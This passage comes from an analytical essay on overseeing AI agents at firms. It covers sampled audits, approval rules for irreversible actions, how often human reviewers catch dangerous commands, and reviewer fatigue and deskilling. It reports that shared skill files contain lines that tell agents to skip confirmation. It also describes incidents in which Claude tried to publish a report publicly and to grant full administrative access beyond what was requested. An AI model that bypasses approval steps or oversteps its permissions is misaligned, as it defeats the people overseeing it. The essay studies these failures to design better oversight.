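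The experiment compared a 4% chance with near certainty, so it can't show how well a 20% chance would have worked. Tax audits provide some evidence that the rate matters. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and had a random half of them audited. The following year they sent some people in both groups letters threatening an audit. Past audits led people to report more income. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleven and colleagues reported that the letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

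Independent records made a much bigger difference. The working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* estimates that people evaded tax on 37% of the income they had to report themselves, but on only 0.3% of the income that third parties reported. A firm can likewise check its agents' payments against the bank's records instead of relying on the agents' own account.

### Why findings have to change the system

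A village head who fears losing an election has a reason to buy all the gravel, but an AI agent faces no such penalty. Finding a mistake in the agent's work changes its later work only if somebody retrains the model, rewrites its instructions or takes away a permission. Telling agents that somebody may check their work might change their behaviour, but the firm would have to test that rather than assume it from studies of taxpayers. Audits can still deter the people around the AI, such as a supplier that will lose its contract if too many errors turn up.

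When somebody does act on a finding, AI is easier to correct than people are. A corrected instruction reaches every copy of the agent at once, whereas a tax authority has to deal with each taxpayer separately.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method that uses a graded sample to decide which answers the AI may release without review. Experts grade answers from a pilot, and the method uses the grades to test possible release rules. A firm could require, for instance, at least 95% confidence that no more than 2% of released answers are wrong. Among the rules that pass, the method chooses the one with the highest estimated automation rate. The experts have to grade answers that the rule would release, because accuracy on other answers doesn't guarantee accuracy on these.

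A change to the model or its tools can also make old evidence useless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes written reliability claims for financial agents that lapse when such a change could alter the behaviour tested. The claims in its two worked examples expire after a month even if nothing changes. A firm that checks less after a run of checks with no errors should therefore return to the higher rate when it installs a new model. If it does so every month and wants to detect a 1% error rate, it needs about 300 new checks a month.

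### Sampling in current use

Companies that use AI for customer service, content moderation or programming seldom publish what share of its work people check. Hsu and colleagues list sampled quality review among 55 controls for financial agents but don't recommend a rate. They also cite the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 pull requests written by agents and reviewed by people, but Stripe appears to review every change rather than a sample.

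The most detailed schemes come from medicine. Utah can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, and since January 2026 the Doctronic service has handled requests to renew prescriptions there. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals soon after the AI has issued them, and in the third they check a random sample. Each later phase begins only if the AI has proved safe in the previous one, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the first phase covers 250 requests in each group of medicines and the second the next 1,000.

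The Utah Department of Commerce also gives pass marks for Legion, another AI renewal service. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, after which monthly random sampling begins. This is a fairly good test of ordinary reliability. An AI whose decisions physicians would disagree with 2% of the time has a 44% chance of passing the first stage but less than a 1% chance of passing both. If they would disagree 0.5% of the time, the AI has about a 96% chance of passing both. However, a disaster that happens once in 10,000 renewals has only a 12% chance of appearing in the 1,250 cases.

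If such a service handled 100,000 renewals, only the first 250 would have waited for a physician, apart from those the AI escalated. Doctronic is far from that. Nonalgorithmic cites figures showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September.

The early results also depend on the standard used to judge them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two supported renewal. Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement, presumably on that basis. Neither figure would meet Legion's first pass mark. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians,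 although the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that, after about three months, none of the reported disagreements had a risk rating above "minor-to-moderate".

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, partly because physicians were still approving every renewal. In October it approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

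The American College of Physicians objects to renewing any prescription without a physician reviewing it at the time. It argues that a request for more tablets may be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. A physician who reads a random sample of files a month later might discover that the AI tends to miss such patients. Utah could then change the rules for later requests, but the patients already missed would have spent that month on the wrong treatment.

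## Requiring approval only for actions that cannot be undone

The review came too late for those patients because nobody could restore the month they had lost. A restrained actor can require approval only for actions that risk irreversible harm like this and let its agents do everything else without waiting.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The argument for this approval rule comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) pointed out that someone who develops a natural area now loses both the area and the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value. Any irreversible mistake takes away later choices in this way, while a reversible one only has to be repaired.

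Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the idea with two periods. In the first, the decision-maker either takes an action that can't be undone or waits. By the second, the uncertainty is gone, and a decision-maker who waited can still act.

Suppose the firm's agents propose to delete an archive of old customer records. Deleting it saves $100 in storage this month and another $900 after that. The firm has a 10% chance of facing a lawsuit in which the archive would be worth $6,000, and it will know by the end of the month whether it faces one.

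| | Lawsuit (10%) | No lawsuit (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the archive for good | $6,000 | $0 | $600 |
| Delete it now | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $6,000 | $900 | $1,410 |
| Delete it now, with a backup that costs $500 to restore | $5,600 | $1,000 | $1,460 |

Without a backup, the firm should wait before deciding whether to delete the archive. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours deletion, because deleting now is $400 better than keeping the archive for good. In Traeger's terms, however, acting now makes sense only if that $400 exceeds the value of being able to delete later ($300) plus the value of what the firm learns in the meantime ($510), which total $810. With a backup, the firm should delete now, because the expected cost of repair is only $50 and waiting would forgo $100 in storage savings.

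Waiting has this benefit only if the firm can learn something in the meantime, a condition the OECD sets in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Otherwise, the firm in the example would delete the archive next month anyway and be $100 worse off. So a sign-off is worth the delay only if the reviewer knows or finds out something that the agents didn't take into account. Even if the reviewer would hear about a lawsuit only half the time, waiting is worth $1,155, which is still more than deleting now is worth.

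*Metis AI* (2026), an essay on digital work that resists automation, argues that systems built to maximise expected value are biased towards irreversible action because they treat each decision as a one-off. I don't think maximising expected value is the cause. The $1,410 in the table is also an expected value, and an agent that included next month's choice in its calculation would wait. But an agent may leave that choice out, or may have no information about the risk of lawsuits, and then a person who knows what is missing can correct it.

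### Which actions count as irreversible

Time runs only one way, so every loss is in a sense irreversible. Sunstein (2008) makes this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, where he complains that the concept is poorly defined. A firm therefore needs a practical test for which actions count as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that users can redirect mid-task, calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation costs too much.

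*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides agents' actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each. The examples here are from the firm that pays suppliers.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading an invoice | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving the old version | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Placing an order that the firm can cancel for a fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
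| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending customer records to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action can be undone only if someone has recorded the full previous state, the agent's owner can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of the agent's actions can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

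People can easily disagree about which of these classes a tool belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, and one of the two then reviewed a sample with AI help. Of 148 new ratings, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a more serious class. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see the change and who could reverse it. If two people who designed the scale together can differ this much, two departments of a firm probably will too.

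### How rare they are, and what approving them costs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the best-known estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) from customers who build on its models. Claude then classified each call from its context. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

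If 0.8% of actions needed approval, a firm would need eight approvals per 1,000 actions. At the median times of 16 to 39 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured, those would take about two to five minutes. The true total is probably higher, because a few slow decisions raise the average above the median. An agent that takes 30 actions an hour, as in the earlier example, needs 33 hours for 1,000 actions, so the firm would lose almost no time to approvals. An agent 1,000 times faster would finish the same actions in two minutes. If it stood idle during four minutes of approvals, it would keep only about a third of its speed.

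The estimate is weak partly because Claude assessed each call separately and couldn't distinguish real transactions from tests. It also often reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the human share as an upper limit. Irreversible actions are so rare that small errors matter too. If Claude mislabelled one in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% would be mistakes. Nearly half of the calls were software work, where agents constantly read and edit files, but even if none of those calls were irreversible, the share among the rest would be only about 1.6%.

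A more cautious definition makes a much bigger difference. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded runs of an older Claude model on two benchmarks of office and customer-service tasks. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the model made 8,761 tool calls. A rule requiring approval for every action rated "compensable" or higher would have stopped 1,904 of them, or 22%. A looser rule covering only high-severity actions would have stopped 12%.

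| Approvals per 1,000 actions | Reviewer's time at 33 seconds each | Reviewer's time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (Anthropic) | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 124 (Waghmare and Sufi, high-severity rule) | 1 hour 9 minutes | 10 hours |
| 217 (Waghmare and Sufi, cautious rule) | 2 hours | 18 hours |

So the claim that this design loses almost none of the gain from automation holds only if "irreversible" is defined narrowly, decisions are quick, or both. With Schulman's "leash", where one sign-off might take an afternoon, even eight approvals would take most of a working week.

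The share of actions that need approval also understates how many jobs have to wait. An agent may take 125 actions to pay a supplier, of which only the last is irreversible. Only 0.8% of its actions then need approval, but every payment waits for a person. Waghmare and Sufi's cautious rule would have let only 119 of the 770 successful runs finish without an approval prompt.

The 73% is harder to interpret because it includes people who directed the agent as well as people who approved its actions, and it doesn't show how often somebody approved the irreversible ones. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). That is roughly the opposite of what a restrained actor wants, assuming that complex tasks also contain the more serious actions. Anthropic suggests involvement falls because approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and because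 experienced users, who may bring harder tasks, trust the agent more.

### From recommendation to product

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit et al., 2023) proposed that users authorise actions that are too important to get wrong even occasionally, such as a large irreversible transfer of money. For everything else, it suggested keeping a record of the agent's actions for the user to read later, provided that actions reviewed only afterwards are easier to reverse. This is close to the division between sign-offs and sampled review. OpenAI also anticipated the main difficulty, which is that users who must approve many actions will decide each one quickly and without enough context.

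Agent platforms have since built versions of this into their products. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve or reject an action, or hand control back so that the person can change the details. AWS, the Amazon division that runs Bedrock, advises customers to send irreversible or high-stakes decisions to a person and warns against treating every action alike. It also recommends time limits and a fallback so that an agent doesn't stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available.

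The companies' rules differ in what triggers approval. A rule covering actions with "real-world consequences" applies to a restaurant booking that the user can cancel, while a rule covering only "irreversible" actions doesn't. The broader rule is easier to apply, since the agent doesn't need to know the restaurant's cancellation policy, but it produces more approval requests.

A line of text can also switch off some of these safeguards. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million "skills", which are shared instruction files that agents load when a task requires them. They estimate that about one in 17 contains a line that loosens human oversight, for instance by telling the agent to publish a change without confirmation. About 70% of these lines apply in all circumstances. Most seem to be there for convenience, and lines that tighten oversight were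 more common overall. An instruction alone can't remove an approval step enforced by the software around the agent, although it can tell the agent how to get around it. If the approval step exists only because another instruction requires it, adding a shared skill may be enough to remove it.

### Who notices, and how soon

Whether a firm can undo an action often depends on what happens afterwards, which the agent can't know in advance. Deleting a file is reversible if the firm keeps backups for 30 days and somebody misses the file within that time. If the chance of noticing is the same every day, then

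chance that nobody notices in time = e^(−*w*/*m*)

where *w* is how long the backup lasts and *m* is the average time until somebody notices. With a 30-day backup and an average of ten days, the firm loses the file for good 5% of the time. If people take 30 days on average, because the file matters only at the end of the quarter, it loses the file 37% of the time. The deletion and the backup are the same in both cases.

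Restoring a backup can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent changed a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and restoring the saved version erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. Similarly, removing a database table that an agent had created removed a row that somebody had added since. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a simple test of the undo function would have passed.

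Even if the sender can delete a sent message, the recipient may already have read it, and a customer who has learned another customer's debts still knows them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even where the software offers a delete button. The harm still varies a lot. A correction an hour later repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time but very little from a false accusation.

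Publishing code is only partly reversible. The author can replace a faulty version within minutes, but can't replace the copies that other people have already made. About half of the 3.8 million skill files in Sanko and Tian's source data were exact copies. People who copied a skill rarely changed its lines about oversight, so a careless instruction can remain in thousands of projects after its author has removed it. If the published code contains a password, the firm can't make it secret again, but can change it if it notices the mistake before somebody uses the password.

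A label based only on an action's name will therefore often be wrong. *POLAR* (2026), a system for screening agents' actions, works out specific steps that would reverse a proposed action and shows them to the reviewer before approval. For example, a reviewer who sees "restore from last night's backup" can check whether that backup ran.

### When reversible steps add up

Like an escalation threshold, an approval rule applied to one action at a time won't detect permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result. Waghmare and Sufi also tested a rule based partly on what the agent had read earlier in the session. It flagged all 29 harmful actions they could trace in recorded attacks, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing, and added only nine approvals across the 1,209 ordinary runs. The whole improvement came from how the rule treated visits to web pages, so it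 may not carry over to other ways that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result.

A reversible step can also become irreversible without any agent taking a forbidden action, because it gets harder to undo as more work depends on it. This happens sooner when agents work faster. Suppose an agent files a supplier under the wrong tax category. Anyone could correct that in a minute on the same day, but other agents then use the category to calculate payments, reports and forecasts. Forty agents that each take 30 actions an hour take 28,800 in a day. If 1% of those depend on the category, correcting it a day later means checking 288 other actions. After a year there may be 100,000 to check, and the firm may decide to leave the mistake uncorrected.

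The delegation as a whole can also become hard to reverse through steps that are each easy to reverse. Suppose ten clerks match the firm's invoices. When one retires, the firm gives the work to agents, a decision it could easily reverse by advertising the job. It does the same nine more times over six years. By then nobody remembers how the accounts worked, the training course has closed and the bank has stopped accepting paper forms. The rule never required anyone's approval, because no single step was irreversible.

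OpenAI warned in 2023 that human expertise might atrophy and leave people entirely dependent on agents, and that some systems might become too disruptive to shut down, as the banking system and the electricity grid are now. In one of its examples, a chatbot handles loan applications and fails 1% of the time, and a few employees deal with the failures. If every copy fails at once, those employees face 100 times their usual load and lending stops. A manager would find it hard to justify paying for spare staff to prepare for an event that has never happened.

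This gap is serious for anyone who hopes that requiring sign-off on irreversible actions will prevent the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The rule protects against single disasters, such as an emptied account or a leaked database, but it can work perfectly while the firm becomes unable to operate without its agents. The option-value argument covers this problem, since a firm that can still do its own accounts has a choice that a dependent rival lacks. But the firm has to apply the argument to the whole delegation. Losing one of ten clerks removes very little of that choice, so a firm that evaluates each departure separately will approve all ten.

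### Making more actions reversible, and reviewing the delegation

An undo period makes an irreversible action reversible for a while. The firm could hold every payment for a fixed time before the money leaves, or move deleted files to a bin. Nobody has to approve anything, and throughput doesn't suffer. But like any veto, it helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, so the formula for backups applies here too. If people take a day on average to spot a bad payment, a one-hour hold misses 96% of them, while a three-day hold catches 95%. A three-day delay hardly matters for an invoice due at the end of the month, but it would ruin a business that sells same-day transfers.

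Staged release limits how much harm an action can do before anybody notices. For example, agents with a new price list for 10,000 customers can email it to 100 of them and wait a day before sending the rest. If the prices are wrong and one recipient in 20 would complain, there is a 99% chance that at least one complaint arrives in time to spare the other 9,900 customers the mistake. If only one in 1,000 would complain, the chance is about 10%, and the firm will probably send the rest. Staged release doesn't help with an action that happens only once, such as deleting the archive.

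Cumulative limits directly address the risk that small actions add up. The payments approved in advance for 40 suppliers, at up to $5,000 each, could total $200,000. A further limit of $50,000 a day across all agents would bring in a person before the total became dangerous. This limit has to apply to the agents' combined spending, or they could exceed it together while each stayed below it. Money is easy to add up, but it is harder to set a limit on disclosure, where ten harmless facts about a customer may together identify them, or on the number of changes since a person last understood the whole system.

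None of these measures would have preserved the clerks' skills. Doing so requires periodic review of the delegation itself. OpenAI's 2023 proposals offer a starting point, with agents that stop at intervals until a person reviews and reauthorises them. If nobody does the review, the agents stay stopped. But a person who can no longer do the work has little choice except to reauthorise them.

A better review would test whether the firm could still take the work back from the agents. It could switch them off for one working day each quarter and have its staff do the accounts by hand. With about 65 working days in a quarter, the firm would lose at most about 1.5% of the agents' output. The larger expense would be the wages of enough people to make the test meaningful. If keeping two trained clerks costs $120,000 a year, and a failure that only they could fix would cost $3 million, they are worth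 keeping when the chance of such a failure is above 4% a year. A firm that fails the test can still hire and train people, unless the other firms in its industry have also let their clerks go.

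## What human reviewers catch

How well an approval step protects a firm depends on the reviewer's catch rate. A firm can require approval for every irreversible action and keep 99% of the time its agents save, but still lose its money to the first fraudster who tries because the employee who approves payments never refuses one.

The payment examples mostly assumed a catch rate of 50%. Hossain and colleagues measured rates of 45% to 76%, but half of the requests in their study were harmful. In a much larger trial in 2026, each person saw a single dangerous request among many ordinary ones, and people did far worse.

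### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic published the trial when it made auto mode, its automated check on a coding agent's actions, the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

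| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

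The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. At 16 seconds per decision, the fastest median time in Hossain and colleagues' study, a reviewer would get through 50 prompts in about 13 minutes.

The setting was artificial, and it is hard to tell whether that made testers more or less careful. They had no code or customers of their own to lose, so a developer whose own work was at risk would probably look harder. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The decline within sessions may be partly a selection effect, because the testers who reached 50 prompts could be the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, or how often testers refused harmless ones.

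Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and the trial supported a decision that makes the product more convenient. The programmer Simon Willison, who commented on the announcement the next day, found the fatigue believable but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

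Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Its safety systems flagged some sessions in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, that would lower auto mode's percentage without making it safer.

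Human approval did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action stopped about 60% of these, and that an automated reviewer stopped about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

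Both studies may well be right. Yan's participants encountered a bad action every two or three prompts and finished after 18 prompts, whereas Anthropic's testers encountered one in a whole session. A firm whose agents rarely take bad actions is closer to Anthropic's test.

### Reviewers who do look

Some reviewers miss problems even when they try to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They tested the code and looked at its output, but not in ways that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so a firm will learn very little by asking its reviewers whether they feel sure.

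Field data suggest that scrutiny also declines over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu, Jia and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

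Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply getting more lenient. Yu and colleagues read the drop in comments as a sign of habituation. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code would also attract fewer comments. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so it's unclear whether these reviewers had become careless or had correctly learned to trust the agents.

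### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The trial is better evidence of what reviewers catch because the vendor knew which command was bad.

When Claude presents a plan, though, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of them presumably just wanted something else, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. But these users are reading the plan and changing what happens next, so their oversight is more than nominal.

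A plan is easier to judge than a command, because it describes in ordinary language something the user already has opinions about. Users often can't tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start this way, with permission checks switched off.

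People already concentrate on planning when they have the choice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

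A typical session had about four instructions from the user, each followed by about ten actions. Approving all 40 actions at 16 seconds each would take about 11 minutes. The user could instead spend five minutes reading one plan properly and still save time.

Knowing the subject also helps. Sessions with apparent novices had verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above, even after Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work. This is a correlation, and it concerns success, not harm. But it suggests that a firm gets more from an accountant's judgement about which payments to make than from the accountant's opinion of a shell command.

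Approving the plan isn't enough, because agents improvise some of their worst actions. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Neither action would have appeared in a sensible plan, and auto mode stopped both. It therefore seems best for humans to review the plan and the few irreversible actions, with an automated check on everything else.

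Plan approval might also become less effective if firms relied on it more heavily. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what the agent will do. No one has yet run a test with 1,053 people to measure how many notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

### When more review catches less

A 16-second click costs 27 cents if the reviewer costs $60 an hour. Under the earlier escalation rule, with a possible loss of $10,000 and a 13.6% catch rate, the click is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds about one in 5,000. But this calculation leaves out how each click affects the reviewer's attention to the next one.

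Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

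Suppose agents propose 100 actions, of which 11 are dangerous. An automated filter sends 50 of them to this reviewer, including ten of the dangerous ones, spread evenly through the queue. The reviewer's reliability averages 87% over those 50 reviews, so the reviewer stops 8.7 of the ten. If the firm instead sends all 100, average reliability falls to 56% and the reviewer stops only 6.1 of the 11.

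The extra reviews do harm here because the filter sorts actions well. They include only one dangerous action and tire the reviewer before some of the other ten arrive. If the filter had picked its 50 actions at random, the reviewer would have stopped only 4.8 dangerous actions, and sending every action for review would have been better. A firm should find out how well its filter works before it cuts the number of review requests.

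Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. An AI model or a set of fixed rules scored each action's risk, and the simulation tried different thresholds for escalation.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
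| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation without human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, and real employees can rest overnight, so 64% isn't a suitable target. The general shape of the result is more plausible because it requires only a reviewer who gets worse with volume and a filter that can tell most risky actions from safe ones.

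In the example with 100 actions, the firm does even better by hiring a second reviewer. If each reviews 50 actions, together they stop 9.6 of the 11 dangerous ones.

### Stronger AI and weaker review

Human involvement can also make good work worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with help from one of 13 AI models or without AI. Experts graded the results out of seven, and for analytical tasks they also graded what the models produced alone.

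People without AI averaged 3.52 on the analytical tasks. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best model averaged more than 6. People with AI help averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the weakest models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse.

Compared with unaided work, the best models alone gained about 2.5 points, while people using them gained 0.8, about a third as much. Each year of progress in the models still cut people's time per task by about 8%, so a restrained actor that measured only its speed would not notice the lost quality.

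Participants in the trial did the task themselves with a chatbot's help and could use as much or as little of its answer as they liked, so it wasn't quite a test of review. A reviewer who can only approve a report or send it back can't make a good one worse by rewriting it. The tasks were also short, and the chatbots lacked most of the tools that agents now have. A restrained actor should probably give reviewers a veto over the AI's work and be cautious about letting them edit it.

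Better AI also makes careful reviewers more expensive. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right too, so a firm that pays for correct results gives its reviewers little reason to check.

Suppose a proper check of a payment takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents, and finds any mistake. The firm pays the reviewer a bonus for each payment that turns out to be correct. If a share *p* of the AI's payments are wrong, checking raises the chance of the bonus by *p*, so the bonus must be at least $0.50/*p* to make checking worthwhile. The minimum bonus is therefore $5 at an error rate of 10%, $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%. The firm pays it on almost every payment, because almost all of them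 are correct.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no pay rule based only on the accuracy of the final output avoids this problem. Cleverer rules might slow the rise in necessary pay, but it still grows without limit as errors become rarer. Their solution is to plant known mistakes. If one payment in 20 is a planted fake and the reviewer earns $10 for each fake caught, checking earns the reviewer 50 cents per payment, however good the AI is, and costs the firm the same amount in bonuses.

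The proof doesn't cover a bounty for catching real mistakes, which would also be cheap on average. But if a reviewer checks 12 payments an hour and 0.1% contain errors, they would wait about two working weeks between bounties, which may not be often enough to keep them interested.

These models assume that reviewers respond only to money and effort. Breast screening is a substantial counterexample to Knowledge at Wharton's warning that professional norms alone won't sustain attention. In the half of Sweden's MASAI trial without AI, only about seven women in 1,000 had a cancer that doctors found at screening or before the next screening, and radiologists found 74% of those cancers at screening. So rarity alone doesn't make human review fail. But these radiologists are specialists whose job is to read scans, while a developer who gets a permission prompt is trying to do something else.

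A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 5%, the bad payments that get through fall from 50 in 10,000 to about ten, although almost none of the improvement comes from the reviewer. That low catch rate may be acceptable for ordinary mistakes, but it is much less so if the firm keeps a reviewer because it fears a rare failure that ordinary error rates don't reveal.

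### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers also need to know the work, which they learn by doing it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

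This conflicts with speed. A firm that asks its accountant to approve eight actions in 1,000 delays its agents very little, but the accountant gets hardly any practice at the other 992. The design that delays agents least today may therefore leave the firm with the least competent reviewer in five years.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the AI could also get worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries make the next reviewer's job even harder.

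Their paper argues a position and reports no experiment. It draws on research about deskilling in several fields, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. None of this measures how fast competent reviewers of agents lose their skill. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change. Their reply seems fair for now, but it is a prediction, and skill loss is too slow to test in a short experiment.

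### Remedies

Turan's simulation supports the obvious remedy of asking reviewers less often, but Yan's experiment suggests that firms should be careful how they do it. A third group in the experiment set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, 20 percentage points less than people who had to decide on each action, and writing the rules took about as much time as they saved on prompts.

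Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Asking people less often evidently doesn't help much if they approve the remaining requests.

Better prompts have stronger support, since the screen that explained an action's consequences had the highest catch rate in Hossain and colleagues' study. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, also recommends making clear what an action would do and whether it can be undone. It suggests, in effect, separate buttons for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't propose the same idea again in different words.

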